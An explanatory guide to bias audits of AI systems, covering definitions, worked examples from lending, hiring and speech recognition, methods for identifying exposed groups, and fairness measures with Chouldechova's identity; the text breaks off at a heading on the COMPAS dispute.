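# Auditing AI systems for bias: who is exposed, what the model does, and what its human operators add

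## What is a bias audit, and where can bias enter?

A bias audit is a structured check of whether an AI system's outputs, or the decisions people make with them, differ unjustifiably between groups. These systems rank job applicants, price loans, match faces against police photographs and select benefit claims for investigation. In most of these settings, an operator such as a recruiter, police officer or caseworker reads the output and decides what to do. If a group is treated worse, the cause may therefore be the model, the operator or something that happened before either was involved.

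In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collect 341 academic studies in the field and define an audit as an independent assessment of a specific target, made so that someone can hold the system to account. By this definition, engineers who compute a fairness score on their own model while building it are doing ordinary testing, not an audit.

### Disparity, bias and discrimination

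A disparity is a measured difference between groups, and it is not necessarily wrong. *AI bias* (Poama and Fosch-Villaronga, 2025) adopts the philosopher Thomas Kelly's definition of bias as "a systematic departure from a [genuine] norm or standard of correctness". Systematic errors, unlike random ones, do not balance out on average. Discrimination is the legal term, and US courts recognise two kinds. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, describes both. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying a neutral-looking rule that disproportionately harms a protected group.

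Comparing prices alone can mislead an auditor. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined 79,251 personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019. Software set every price without using race or gender. Women paid 19.6% interest on average and men 19.7%, so a price comparison would have found almost no disparity. But 10.5% of women defaulted against 11.8% of men, and the lender earned 9.1% a year on loans to women against 8.3% on loans to men, so the software had overcharged women relative to their risk. Black borrowers paid more than White borrowers (20.2% against 19.4%), but they also defaulted more (13.4% against 10.7%), and the lender earned only 7.7% a year on their loans, so the software had undercharged them relative to their risk.

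The researchers traced both results to poor calibration, meaning that a given score did not correspond to the same real probability in every group. The lender withheld its risk score, so they rebuilt a model from the same inputs. It overestimated women's risk slightly and underestimated Black borrowers' risk by more. Adding race and gender to the inputs corrected both errors, but US lending law forbids using either, so correcting a possible disparate impact this way would have been disparate treatment. The study covers one lender, which had to infer race and gender from borrowers' names. It also measures correctness by repayment, which takes as given whatever made some borrowers less able to repay. Even so, an auditor who compared only average prices would have missed that women were overcharged and misread the position of Black borrowers.

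The same problem arises wherever groups differ in something relevant to the decision. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes how a simple comparison can make a system look biased when its rankings correlate with gender only through a legitimate feature such as education, and can make a system look fair when it ranks a woman below a man with identical qualifications.

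### One case from purpose to outcome

To find where a disparity starts, an auditor has to trace the system from its purpose through the data, model score, threshold, operator and decision to the outcome. Galdon Clavell's *Checklist for AI Auditing*, written for the European Data Protection Board, separates the model (the trained algorithm) from the system (all the technology around it) and the process (the work from intake to the use of the decision). Galdón-Clavell (2026) later examined a whole process on real records in *Applied and Filtered*, analysing about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, from September 2017 to September 2022. The agency's analysts search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue and send shortlists to employers.

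The employer sets the purpose and can exclude people before any software runs, for instance by using a gendered job title or requiring more experience than the job warrants. The agency had no documented protocol for checking vacancies. In systems that make predictions, this first step also determines the target variable, which is the quantity the model learns to predict. A badly chosen target can harm a group even when the predictions are accurate.

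Bias can enter through the data when a group of people is missing from it. Residents aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but the agency's records contained none of them. Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether they had never registered, had been excluded by searches or employers' requirements, or had been removed from the file. Testing the model more thoroughly would not have helped, because people missing from the data produce no errors to count.

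In the next step, scoring, TalentClue matches and ranks profiles using a method that neither the agency nor the auditor could inspect. A model at this stage can reproduce past employers' preferences or rely on a proxy, a variable that stands in for another, as a postcode can for race.

A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the level above which the system recommends, flags or matches. In Barcelona, search filters served this purpose. Analysts could filter directly by sex and age, and nobody recorded which filters they used or whom the search left out. In a test of face recognition, the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. The testers had used the product's default confidence threshold of 80%, and Amazon objected that they should have used the 99% it recommended for public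 safety work. In *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) side with the testers in principle, arguing that auditors learn most from a system in its actual conditions of use, even when these differ from the manual's recommendations.

In Barcelona, a single analyst operated the system for each vacancy, turning the employer's wishes into keywords, reading the resulting profiles and choosing among them. These choices may correct a model's bias or add to it. It was impossible to determine which happened here, because the analysts kept no record of their keywords or their reasons.

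Disparities between women and men appeared when analysts decided whom to shortlist. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, they shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.786, just under the 0.8 threshold for scrutiny in the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb. For full-time jobs the ratio was 0.758. There was no such gap in the lowest-paid jobs or in part-time work.

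Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those recorded as hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. An auditor who compared only registrations and hires would have passed the system. But the agency did not systematically collect information on what employers did with its shortlists, and the data contained nothing on qualifications or experience. Galdón-Clavell could therefore show disparities, but not that they were unjustified or how much of them came from the platform, the analysts or the pool of candidates. Decisions also affect later data, because they change the world from which those data are collected.

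### Sorting the sources of bias

Schwartz and colleagues sort AI bias into three categories. Systemic bias comes from the procedures and norms of institutions, and can occur without anyone being prejudiced. Statistical bias, which they also call computational, comes from errors such as training a model on an unrepresentative sample. Human bias comes from systematic errors in how people think, for example when they fill in missing information. The same category can appear at different stages. Human bias can enter when a development team picks its data as easily as when an analyst skims a list of profiles. Writing for NIST in 2022, Schwartz and colleagues complained that most remedies dealt only with computational bias.

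Poama and Fosch-Villaronga make a distinction that is more useful to an auditor, between bias in AI and bias towards AI. Bias in AI arises during design and development, from flawed data, programmers' choices or the algorithm's own behaviour. Bias towards AI arises in use, when people trust outputs too much or dismiss them without good reason. Excessive trust is called automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output despite available evidence against it. They suggest tackling bias towards AI first, provided human oversight is robust, because a biased output does less damage when nobody defers to it. That seems too hopeful for systems that work by leaving people out, since an analyst in Barcelona, however sceptical, could not reconsider a candidate whom the search never returned.

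When measuring bias, it is useful to separate model bias from operator-induced bias. Model bias is an unjustified disparity present in the outputs before anyone acts on them. Operator-induced bias arises from how operators configure the system and interpret, follow or override its outputs. It includes more than misplaced trust. For example, an analyst who trusts the platform as much as it deserves may still enter a keyword that few women's profiles contain.

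### Counting the errors

Auditors' basic tool for measuring model bias is the confusion matrix, a table of counts that compares what a model predicted with what was true. Suppose a model screens 1,000 benefit claims from one group of people, and investigators later find out the truth about every claim.

| | Claim is fraudulent | Claim is honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 70 | 90 | 160 |
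| Model does not flag it | 30 | 810 | 840 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four rates come straight off the table:

- The selection rate, the share of the whole group that the model flags, is 160/1,000, or 16%.
- The false positive rate, the share of honest claims that the model flags, is 90/900, or 10%.
- The false negative rate, the share of fraudulent claims that it misses, is 30/100, or 30%.
- Precision, the share of flagged claims that really are fraudulent, is 70/160, or about 44%.

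An auditor fills in one such table per group and compares them. If the model flags 180 of 900 honest claims in a second group, that group's false positive rate is 20%, and its honest claims are flagged twice as often as the first group's. Which rate matters most depends on what a flag does to a person. A fraud flag leads to an investigation, so false positives harm honest people. In hiring, where a flag means an interview, false negatives harm good candidates whom the model passes over. Which group is worse off can also depend on the rate being compared.

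The hard part of an audit is usually finding out the true outcome in each case. An office that investigates only the claims its model flags learns nothing about the claims it doesn't flag. Coots and colleagues could observe repayment only on loans that the platform had made. Auditors can calculate a selection rate without knowing who should have been selected, which helps explain why they rely on it so heavily. For the same reason, a selection rate alone cannot show whether a disparity is justified.

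### Who audits, and what they can see

An organisation can audit its own system, hire an outside firm to do it, or be audited by someone it did not choose. Sources label these auditors differently. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract with the audited organisation "internal", including a hired firm, while *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) counts third-party firms as external. It is safer to classify auditors by who appoints and pays them, which is how *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades independence. The lowest grade is for organisations that review themselves, and the next is for colleagues who answer to the same managers. An outside firm that the audited organisation pays ranks above both. The highest grade is for an auditor whom someone else appoints and pays, and who can enforce a right of access. Most third-party algorithm audits today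 are done by firms that the audited organisation pays.

More independent auditors tend to have less access. In-house teams can examine almost everything, but outsiders put little trust in their findings. Researchers and journalists can choose their own questions, but developers decide who can access their models and how. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that people who probe models without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats.

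An auditor with black-box access can submit inputs to a system and see only its outputs. This is enough to test whether changing a name changes a score. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system, and warns that broader access can expose trade secrets or weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, stress that the results depend heavily on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. A system can pass simple statistical tests of non-discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning, and a developer who knows the tests in advance can tune the model to pass them.

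Decision records, a different kind of evidence, show what the system produced for real people and what operators then did. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes a similar position, typical of a company that deploys someone else's model and has the logs but not the model's internals. Records can show at which step a disparity arises, as they did in Barcelona, but not why the model produced its outputs. Full access adds the model's internals, training data and documentation, which may let the auditor trace a disparity to a particular design choice. But even an auditor with every parameter of a model cannot tell what the operators did with its scores without decision records.

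### Where the method comes from

Testing a decision-maker from outside is much older than AI. Vecchione and colleagues recount how American civic organisations worked with researchers in the 1940s and 1950s to document racial discrimination. No statute yet protected civil rights, so these groups had to rely on persuasion, which required evidence. Oh and Yinger, reviewing research on housing discrimination, date the first paired tests in housing to the 1950s. In a paired test, two applicants who differ only in a sign of group membership approach the same decision-maker. Gaddis (2018), in *Audit Studies*, gives the example of a Black couple and a white couple visiting the same estate agent. For Schuman, Singer and Donovan's *Discriminatory behavior in New York restaurants*, forty-nine Black and white volunteers tested restaurants in teams and returned each night for debriefing.

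This design addresses the problem with the loan data. The National Academies' *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) treats discrimination as a problem of causal inference. Prejudice is one of several possible causes of a disparity, and an experiment can isolate it. Researchers later replaced live testers with fictitious letters and CVs, which are cheaper and easier to control. Software is even more convenient to test because an auditor can query it thousands of times.

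AI audits also inherited a weakness from this kind of test, which examines one moment in a longer process. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 field experiments on racial discrimination in hiring. Most of the experiments stopped at the invitation to interview, and only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. The analysis found substantial further discrimination after the invitation.

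## How do auditors work out which groups a system could harm?

A bias audit compares groups, so someone must first choose them. Protected characteristics are the obvious start, but that list is much the same for every system, while the people a system could harm depend on what it does and where. Auditors therefore look for exposed groups, the people a system's errors or effects would harm most in a given deployment context. That context includes where the system is used, who uses it, on whom, and for what decision.

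### From the decision to a ranked list

Few practitioners have published how they go about this. Hasan, Brown and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, draw on four years of assessing systems for clients. They first list every harm they can think of and everyone it could reach, using research papers, news reports and interviews with users, developers and support staff. Only afterwards do they judge which harms matter most, so that nobody drops a group before looking into it. In smaller steps, the work runs like this:

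1. State the decision that the output feeds into.
2. Name the error that would do the harm. A wrong flag and a missed case rarely hurt the same people.
3. List everyone affected, including people who never use the system. A recruiter uses CV-screening software, but applicants bear its mistakes.
4. Compare the people the system will meet in deployment with those in its training and test data.
5. Write down the protected characteristics, then add the groups that the context creates, such as people with a strong accent, low literacy, a particular disability, insecure migration status or a poor connection.
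6. Look for proxies, and for intersections such as older migrant women, whose problems can vanish in the averages for women, migrants and older people.
7. Rank the groups by how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

Auditors can also start from a known weakness and work out which groups it could harm. Hasan and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is bad at recognising small bodies and loses track of anything that passes behind another vehicle. These weaknesses put children, pedestrians and cyclists at risk. Similarly, a police force that searches faces against a database of mugshots exposes the people in the database to harm.

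To rank the groups, auditors multiply the size of each harm by its likelihood, then do the same for the closest alternative without AI. If they also multiply by the number of people affected, small groups can rank too low. Suppose 500 people each face a 10% risk of some harm and 100,000 others face a 0.1% risk. The large group would rank higher, with 100 expected victims to the small group's 50, even though each member of the small group is a hundred times more likely to be harmed. Ranking by risk per person as well as by total is safer.

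### One speech recogniser, two deployments

Suppose a hospital uses a speech recogniser to turn doctors' dictation into notes, and an ambulance control room uses the same software to transcribe emergency calls.

In the hospital, the software turns doctors' speech into notes for patients' records. A doctor can fix a garbled word in a few seconds. A fluent sentence that the doctor never said is much worse, because someone skimming the note may miss it. Doctors whose speech the software transcribes poorly lose time on corrections, but the greater danger is to their patients, who never use the software. If doctors trained abroad work mostly in certain clinics, the patients of those clinics become an exposed group that is not on any list of protected characteristics.

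Copenhagen's emergency service has a tool to help control-room staff decide whether to treat a call as life-threatening. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes how one model transcribes the call and a second reads the text and flags a suspected cardiac arrest. The harmful error is a missed arrest. If the first model leaves out the words "not breathing", the second has nothing to flag. Callers are exposed to this error if they have an accent, are using a second language, are children or have a bad line. Someone phoning about their own stroke may also be harder to transcribe, because a stroke can slur speech.

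Auditors can easily compare the wrong people. *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls* found that software recognised strokes better than call-takers did, and checked the result by the patient's age and sex. But the software depends on what the caller says, and the caller may not be the patient, so comparing groups of patients would not reveal a problem with callers' accents.

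To find out which speakers a speech recogniser handles badly, researchers compare word error rates. A word error rate is the number of words the software gets wrong, omits or adds, divided by the number spoken. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems and found average rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, as *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) recounts. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues tested nine openly available models on about 43,000 recordings. The table gives word error rates for two of them, OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 and the newer Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. The ethnicity and age figures come from US speakers who all read the same sentences, and the accent figures come from a separate collection.

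| Speakers | Whisper-large-v3 | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9.4% | 2.8% |
| Black | 10.2% | 8.5% |
| Asian | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Aged 31–45 | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Aged 46–65 | 11.4% | 2.8% |
| US accent | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Indian accent | 19.0% | 7.8% |

Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group on all nine speech recognition models, but much else varied by model. Speakers aged 46 to 65, for example, had the highest error rate of any age group with Whisper-large-v3 and the lowest with Qwen3. An auditor who reused one model's list of exposed groups for the other would have focused on the wrong age group.

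First language was a misleading guide to which speakers were at risk. Whisper-large-v3 made more errors with native English speakers (8.2%) than with native Mandarin speakers (3.8%). Ginjala and colleagues attribute this to the native English speakers in the collection being disproportionately Black and Native American. Error rates can also differ by gender among speakers of the same dialect. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026), men who spoke the dialect had higher error rates than women in every analysis, though the difference was statistically significant only in some.

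For dictation, the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. Half of Whisper-large-v3's errors on Indian-accented speech were added words, and about 9% of those additions changed the meaning. In one recording, "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". A hospital that buys this model and has many Indian doctors should put them and their patients near the top of its list of groups at risk. There is less evidence on dictation itself. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports about the same error rate for messages in a mostly South Asian accent as for the rest, but there were only 25 such messages, 16 of them were recorded with a fan running, and the reader was switching accents on purpose.

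Calls to control rooms can contain noise, distress and gaps in speech, and these can change which group is worst off. With moderate background noise, Qwen3's error rate for Indian accents rose from 7.8% to 11.3%, while its rate for Canadian accents fell slightly. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted long silences, Whisper-large-v3's error rate fell from 19.2% to 14.5% for Indian accents but rose from 7.7% to 30.4% for speakers from England. A caller who puts down the phone to start chest compressions leaves a similar gap. However, the test used artificial silences in read speech, so real calls may not produce the same figures.

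Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan (2025) argue in *TRIDENT* that Caribbean emergency callers who normally speak standard English slip towards creole in a crisis. They cite an error rate of 89% on Jamaican Patois for an unadapted Whisper speech-recognition model, and 30% for a smaller version trained on Patois. If they are right, the software is least reliable when callers are most frightened. They propose sending a call to a human sooner when the software has low confidence in its transcript, especially if the caller sounds distressed. They have not yet tested the design on real Caribbean emergency calls.

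It matters how the software compares with human call-takers, who also miss cardiac arrests. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that up to 25% go unrecognised in the first call. Software could therefore save lives overall and still serve some callers worse than others. Hasan and colleagues would count that uneven distribution as a significant harm even if total harm fell.

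### Putting the groups on paper

Auditors can record all this in an ethical matrix, a grid of stakeholders against concerns. *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides for the California State Assembly, gives four steps: identify stakeholders inside and outside the organisation, ask them for their concrete legal or ethical concerns, colour the cells by priority, and design a statistical test and a remedy for each key risk. For the control room, a simple version might look like this, with illustrative ratings:

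| | Emergency missed | False alarm | Recording misused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | High | Low | Medium |
| Caller with an accent or a bad line | High | Low | Medium |
| Others waiting for an ambulance | Low | Medium | Low |
| Call-taker | Medium | Medium | Low |

The auditor then turns each "high" into something measurable. For the second row, the auditor could compare the share of confirmed cardiac arrests that the software missed among callers with and without a strong accent. The grid also makes it harder to forget people who have no contact with the software, such as those waiting for an ambulance, but it doesn't help with stakeholders nobody thought to list.

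### Who is missing from the data?

Auditors can use demographic benchmarking to compare each group's share of the data with its expected share of the deployment population. In *Demographic Benchmarking*, Galdon Clavell, González-Sendino and Vazquez (2025) subtract each group's actual share (R) from its expected share (P), then add up the absolute differences to get a total disparity. Small groups barely affect that total, so they also calculate a normalised version, which divides each absolute difference by P and then averages the results over the groups.

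One analysis compared applicants on three hiring tools with the US population, using applicant numbers from audits published under New York City's law on automated hiring. On one platform, RippleMatch, American Indian and Alaska Native women made up 0.16% of applicants, against 0.31% of Americans aged 16 and over. The gap is only 0.15 percentage points, but it means that about half the women expected from their share of the population were missing. White women made up 5.5% of applicants, against an expected 28.1%, and Asian men made up 34.8%, against an expected 3.3%.

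None of these gaps proves bias. The jobs on offer and the platform's visibility affect who applies, and the audits did not say where the applicants lived. The national population may also be the wrong comparison for a particular vacancy. But comparing against the applicant pool can also mislead. In *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing*, Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders imagine a company with such a bad reputation among women that only very strong female candidates apply. The company knows this and accepts women and men at equal rates. A model trained on its records learns to require stronger qualifications from women, yet its selection rates look fair. Only a comparison with the outside population would show that women are underrepresented among the applicants.

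For dictation software, the right benchmark is the list of staff who will use it. For emergency calls, it is everyone who might call, including tourists and undocumented migrants, whom a census may not count. Some people will not appear in either set of figures. A deaf person who cannot use a voice-only line produces no transcription errors, and an employment database that left out Barcelona's residents over 55 recorded no errors for them.

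### Audits with the people affected

Such gaps are one reason to involve the affected communities. Eticas, the auditing organisation that Gemma Galdon Clavell founded, runs what it calls community-led audits. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, sets out the process in nine steps. The auditor and the community choose the system together, study its context, map the stakeholders, find out what data they can lawfully get, build alliances and design the method. They then collect data, analyse it and draw up recommendations. Under European data protection law, community members can also demand copies of the data a company holds on them and pass them to the auditor.

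Three Eticas cases show how community groups can help outside auditors. In Spain, Zurich Insurance software estimates age, smoking status and body mass index from a face scan to price life insurance. Eticas examined its effects on people with Down syndrome, and a local association that had long worked with them recruited the participants. To study whether ride-hailing apps offer worse prices or service in Roma settlements, Eticas needed to know where the settlements were. Official records were lacking, but a Roma organisation had its own map. In Catalonia, Eticas examined RisCanvi, which estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Interviews arranged with a prisoners' rights group revealed that the people most directly affected were the least aware that the system existed.

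Eticas is describing its own method and has not compared its findings with what an expert working alone would have found. The approach also favours communities that already have an organisation to speak for them.

In a more controlled test, described in *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 members of the public to assess 13 public-sector systems. Participants named at least one group that the researchers had marked as at risk in 81.5% of responses, but on average they named only about half of the marked groups. They usually spotted race and national origin but missed gender half the time, age more than half the time, and parental status about 70% of the time. They also named groups that the researchers had not marked for any system, such as veterans and gay people.

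Jackson and colleagues count these as false positives because the researchers' own list did not include them, but some may be groups that the researchers overlooked. Participants also had to choose identities from a set menu, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether ordinary people can think of groups that aren't listed.

Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, left the choice of groups much more open. They gave 18 people without AI training a credit-rating model and helped each turn their idea of fairness into a measurable test. Of the 47 criteria the participants produced, 15 applied an existing fairness measure, and 13 of those concerned features that the law does not protect. One participant wanted unskilled workers with good credit to have the same chance of a good rating as everyone else. Another wanted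 to protect people over 65 as well as those under 25, the usual protected group in tests on this data.

The most common type of criterion, 18 of the 47, set rules for what the model may use, often by banning features such as gender or whether the applicant had a telephone. Such bans may not deliver what these participants wanted. The online lender that Coots and colleagues studied used neither race nor gender, and still overcharged women relative to their risk. The study that collected the 47 criteria had 18 participants and covered one kind of decision, so it cannot establish what borrowers in general think. It suggests that affected people add groups by looking at how the system works, rather than by consulting a list of protected characteristics.

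### Do people care about the biggest disparities?

General-purpose language models make the first step of the procedure harder, because one model feeds into many different decisions. One response is to map each use case to the bias risks relevant to it, as in the map behind the open-source toolkit LangFair. Another is to search across everyday life. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this, starting from the activities in a US government survey of how Americans spend their time.

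Researchers paired 268 activities with race, gender identity and political ideology, making 804 combinations. For each one, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The model then played 20 characters from every group, and the researchers compared how often each group chose each option. They kept the 506 cases with a statistically significant difference, which covered all 17 areas of life in the survey. In one case, every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. In another, only 25% of very conservative characters completed the census online, compared with all characters in the other groups.

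The 506 cases do not show how common such bias is. When a scenario produced no difference, the model could rewrite it up to three times, and the researchers did not adjust their significance tests for the extra attempts. With four tries at the 5% level, chance alone could have produced up to about 150 cases. When the researchers gave 306 of the scenarios to two other companies' models, the groups came out in the same order more than 90% of the time. But those models played the same characters, so the check cannot rule out quirks in the 20 characters that happened to represent each group.

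Alexander and colleagues then showed pairs of these 306 cases to 500 US adults, who made 8,010 choices about which case more deserved a review. People gave higher priority to cases with high stakes and to those in which every character in a group made the same choice, which they saw as stereotyping. The area of life explained only 6.4% of the variation in priority. Larger disparities got higher priority only for political ideology, where the correlation was weak (0.26). For race and gender identity, it was close to zero. All the measured factors together, including disparity size, explained 30% of the variation.

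Two people shown the same pair of cases picked the same one 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. A shared ranking emerged only from thousands of choices, and it was seriously flawed because people tended not to object to stereotypes that they believed. Gender identity cases ranked lowest overall, and the name-tag case came 276th out of 306. One participant accepted that women would sound an alarm at a stranger's visit because "it definitely fits". An auditor could reasonably use such a crowd to add cases to the list, but not to remove any, since cases that reflect popular prejudices would then escape scrutiny.

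### Groups that nobody listed

All these methods can miss exposed groups, because a list drawn up in advance contains only the groups that somebody thought of. In the speech results, long silences made speakers from England an exposed group, which hardly anyone would have predicted for an English speech recogniser.

Auditors can use software to search the test results for any combination of characteristics with an unusually high error rate. This can reveal groups they hadn't thought to check, but it also produces false alarms. To test for ethnicity, Ginjala and colleagues used recordings of speakers from seven ethnic groups, two genders, four age bands and three income levels, which makes 168 combinations with about 160 recordings each. If the recogniser treated everyone equally, a test at the 5% level would still flag about eight of them. Adding the 21 most common first languages brings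 the number of combinations to 3,528, with fewer than eight recordings each and around 176 false alarms. Stricter tests would remove most of these but miss real problems in small groups. The search is also limited to characteristics that are labelled in the data. One collection recorded ethnicity and the other accent, so no search of either could isolate, say, Black speakers with a Caribbean accent.

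Complaints can reveal groups for which no label exists. Hasan and colleagues compare their test results with users' reports in interviews, news and social media. They also found that many harms to users came from misunderstandings of the product, so a complaint may point to poor communication rather than bias. A lack of complaints is even harder to interpret, because some of the people affected cannot complain, such as prisoners who do not know that RisCanvi exists or patients whose cardiac arrest a detection system missed.

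Open-ended work with communities avoids some of this, because the auditor goes to people instead of waiting for them. It also produces false alarms, though that may not be the right term for the veterans and gay people in Jackson and colleagues' study. How many false alarms an auditor should tolerate depends on the deployment. In a control room, it makes sense to follow up weak leads, because a needless check takes some staff time while missing a group may lead to deaths. To weed out false leads, auditors need to test each suspected group on fresh data, not the data that raised the suspicion. That means collecting more recordings from people willing to state their ethnicity, disability or first language, and those with most to fear from the system may be the least willing.

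## Which fairness measures do audits use, and why do they conflict?

After choosing which groups to compare, auditors must choose a fairness measure. Ferrara describes the usual practice as picking one measure, calculating it on test data and comparing the result with a fixed cut-off such as four-fifths. The verdict can depend entirely on the measure they pick. In the field's best-known dispute, over software that scores criminal defendants, journalists and the vendor applied different measures to the same records and reached opposite conclusions, although both calculated correctly.

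### What each measure compares

In the formulas below, a flag is a yes-or-no output such as "high risk" or "investigate". A positive is someone who actually has the trait or outcome the model is meant to detect, such as a defendant who goes on to reoffend, and a negative is anyone else. P(flag | group A) is the share of group A that the model flags, and P(flag | negative, group A) is the share of group A's negatives that it flags.

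The simplest complaint is that a system flags one group more often than another. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, holds when the selection rates are equal:

P(flag | group A) = P(flag | group B)

The impact ratio can change a great deal depending on whether the auditor counts the good outcome or the bad one. If a fraud model flags 2% of one group and 4% of another, the ratio is 0.5, well below the four-fifths threshold. If the auditor instead counts the people who were not flagged, the rates are 98% and 96%, and the ratio is 0.98.

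Demographic parity is also easy to satisfy unfairly. An employer could interview the best tenth of one group and a random tenth of the other. Ferrara points to models that favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so the two biases cancel out in the totals.

Some auditors compare only people who are alike in a legitimate respect. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) calls this conditional statistical parity and applies it to defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions. Someone has to decide which factors are legitimate, and no model can fail the test if every input counts as legitimate.

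People who have done nothing wrong may complain that the model is more likely to flag them if they belong to a particular group. This is a complaint about unequal false positive rates, and the condition for equality is:

P(flag | negative, group A) = P(flag | negative, group B)

Where a flag brings help, people who needed it and were passed over can object to unequal false negative rates. Here the condition is:

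P(no flag | positive, group A) = P(no flag | positive, group B)

A model that meets both conditions satisfies equalized odds, a term from Moritz Hardt and colleagues.

An operator who acts on flags may worry that they are less reliable for one group. Equal precision, also called predictive parity, rules this out:

P(positive | flag, group A) = P(positive | flag, group B)

Calibration applies the same idea to every score instead of only to flags:

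P(positive | score s, group A) = P(positive | score s, group B), for every s

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that a calibrated score can still have unequal precision between groups. This can happen when one group's flagged members cluster just above the threshold while the other's score far above it.

Calibration does not rule out discrimination either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a court that detains anyone with at least a 30% risk of reoffending, in a place where Black and white defendants both reoffend at a rate of 20%. The court's tool uses arrest records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all 20%. Every score is correct on average, yet the court detains some Black defendants and no white defendants, however dangerous they are. An auditor who had only the scores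 and outcomes could not tell whether the designers had left out useful information.

Finally, an individual may say, "You would have scored me differently if I had been white." Matt Kusner and colleagues turned this into counterfactual fairness. In the summary by Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, a predictor's output for a person must stay the same in a world where that person's protected characteristic differs:

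score(this person as a member of group A) = score(this person as a member of group B)

Changing the entry for race on a form is not enough, because a different race might also have meant a different address, school or arrest record. Nobody can observe what would have been different, so the auditor needs a causal model of what race affects, and people can reasonably disagree about the model.

### Why the measures conflict

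Suppose a share b of a group are positives. This is the group's base rate. The model catches a share TPR of them (the true positive rate, which is one minus the false negative rate), so correct flags make up b × TPR of the whole group. If precision is PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying the two gives the wrong flags as a share of the group, and dividing by the share who are negatives, 1 − b, gives the false positive rate:

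FPR = b/(1 − b) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

This relationship, known as Chouldechova's identity, follows from how the rates are defined, so it holds however the model works. If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and true positive rate, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 people, with precision and the true positive rate both at 0.6.

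| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Positives | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| Negatives | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

Closing the gap in false positive rates would make another measure worse. Raising group B's rate to 40% would produce 280 wrong flags alongside the 180 correct ones, lowering that group's precision to 39%. Lowering group A's rate to 17% would allow only about 86 wrong flags. To keep precision at 0.6, the model could then make only about 129 correct flags, so it would catch 26% of group A's positives instead of 60%.

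The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, because the first term of the formula is then the same for both groups. It also disappears if the model predicts perfectly, because it then makes no wrong flags in either group. Equal base rates make equal error rates possible but don't guarantee them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two groups with the same average risk, one of which had more people at very high risk. A single threshold flagged more of that group and gave it a higher false positive rate.

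Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores with no threshold applied. They required scores to be calibrated within each group, positives to have the same average score (y) in both groups, and negatives to have the same average score (x) in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate (b), so b = b × y + (1 − b) × x, which rearranges to x = b/(1 − b) × (1 − y). Two groups with different base rates can share the same x and y only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction.

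Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof applies to any way of assigning risk scores, so replacing the software with a panel of judges would not avoid the problem.

### The COMPAS dispute

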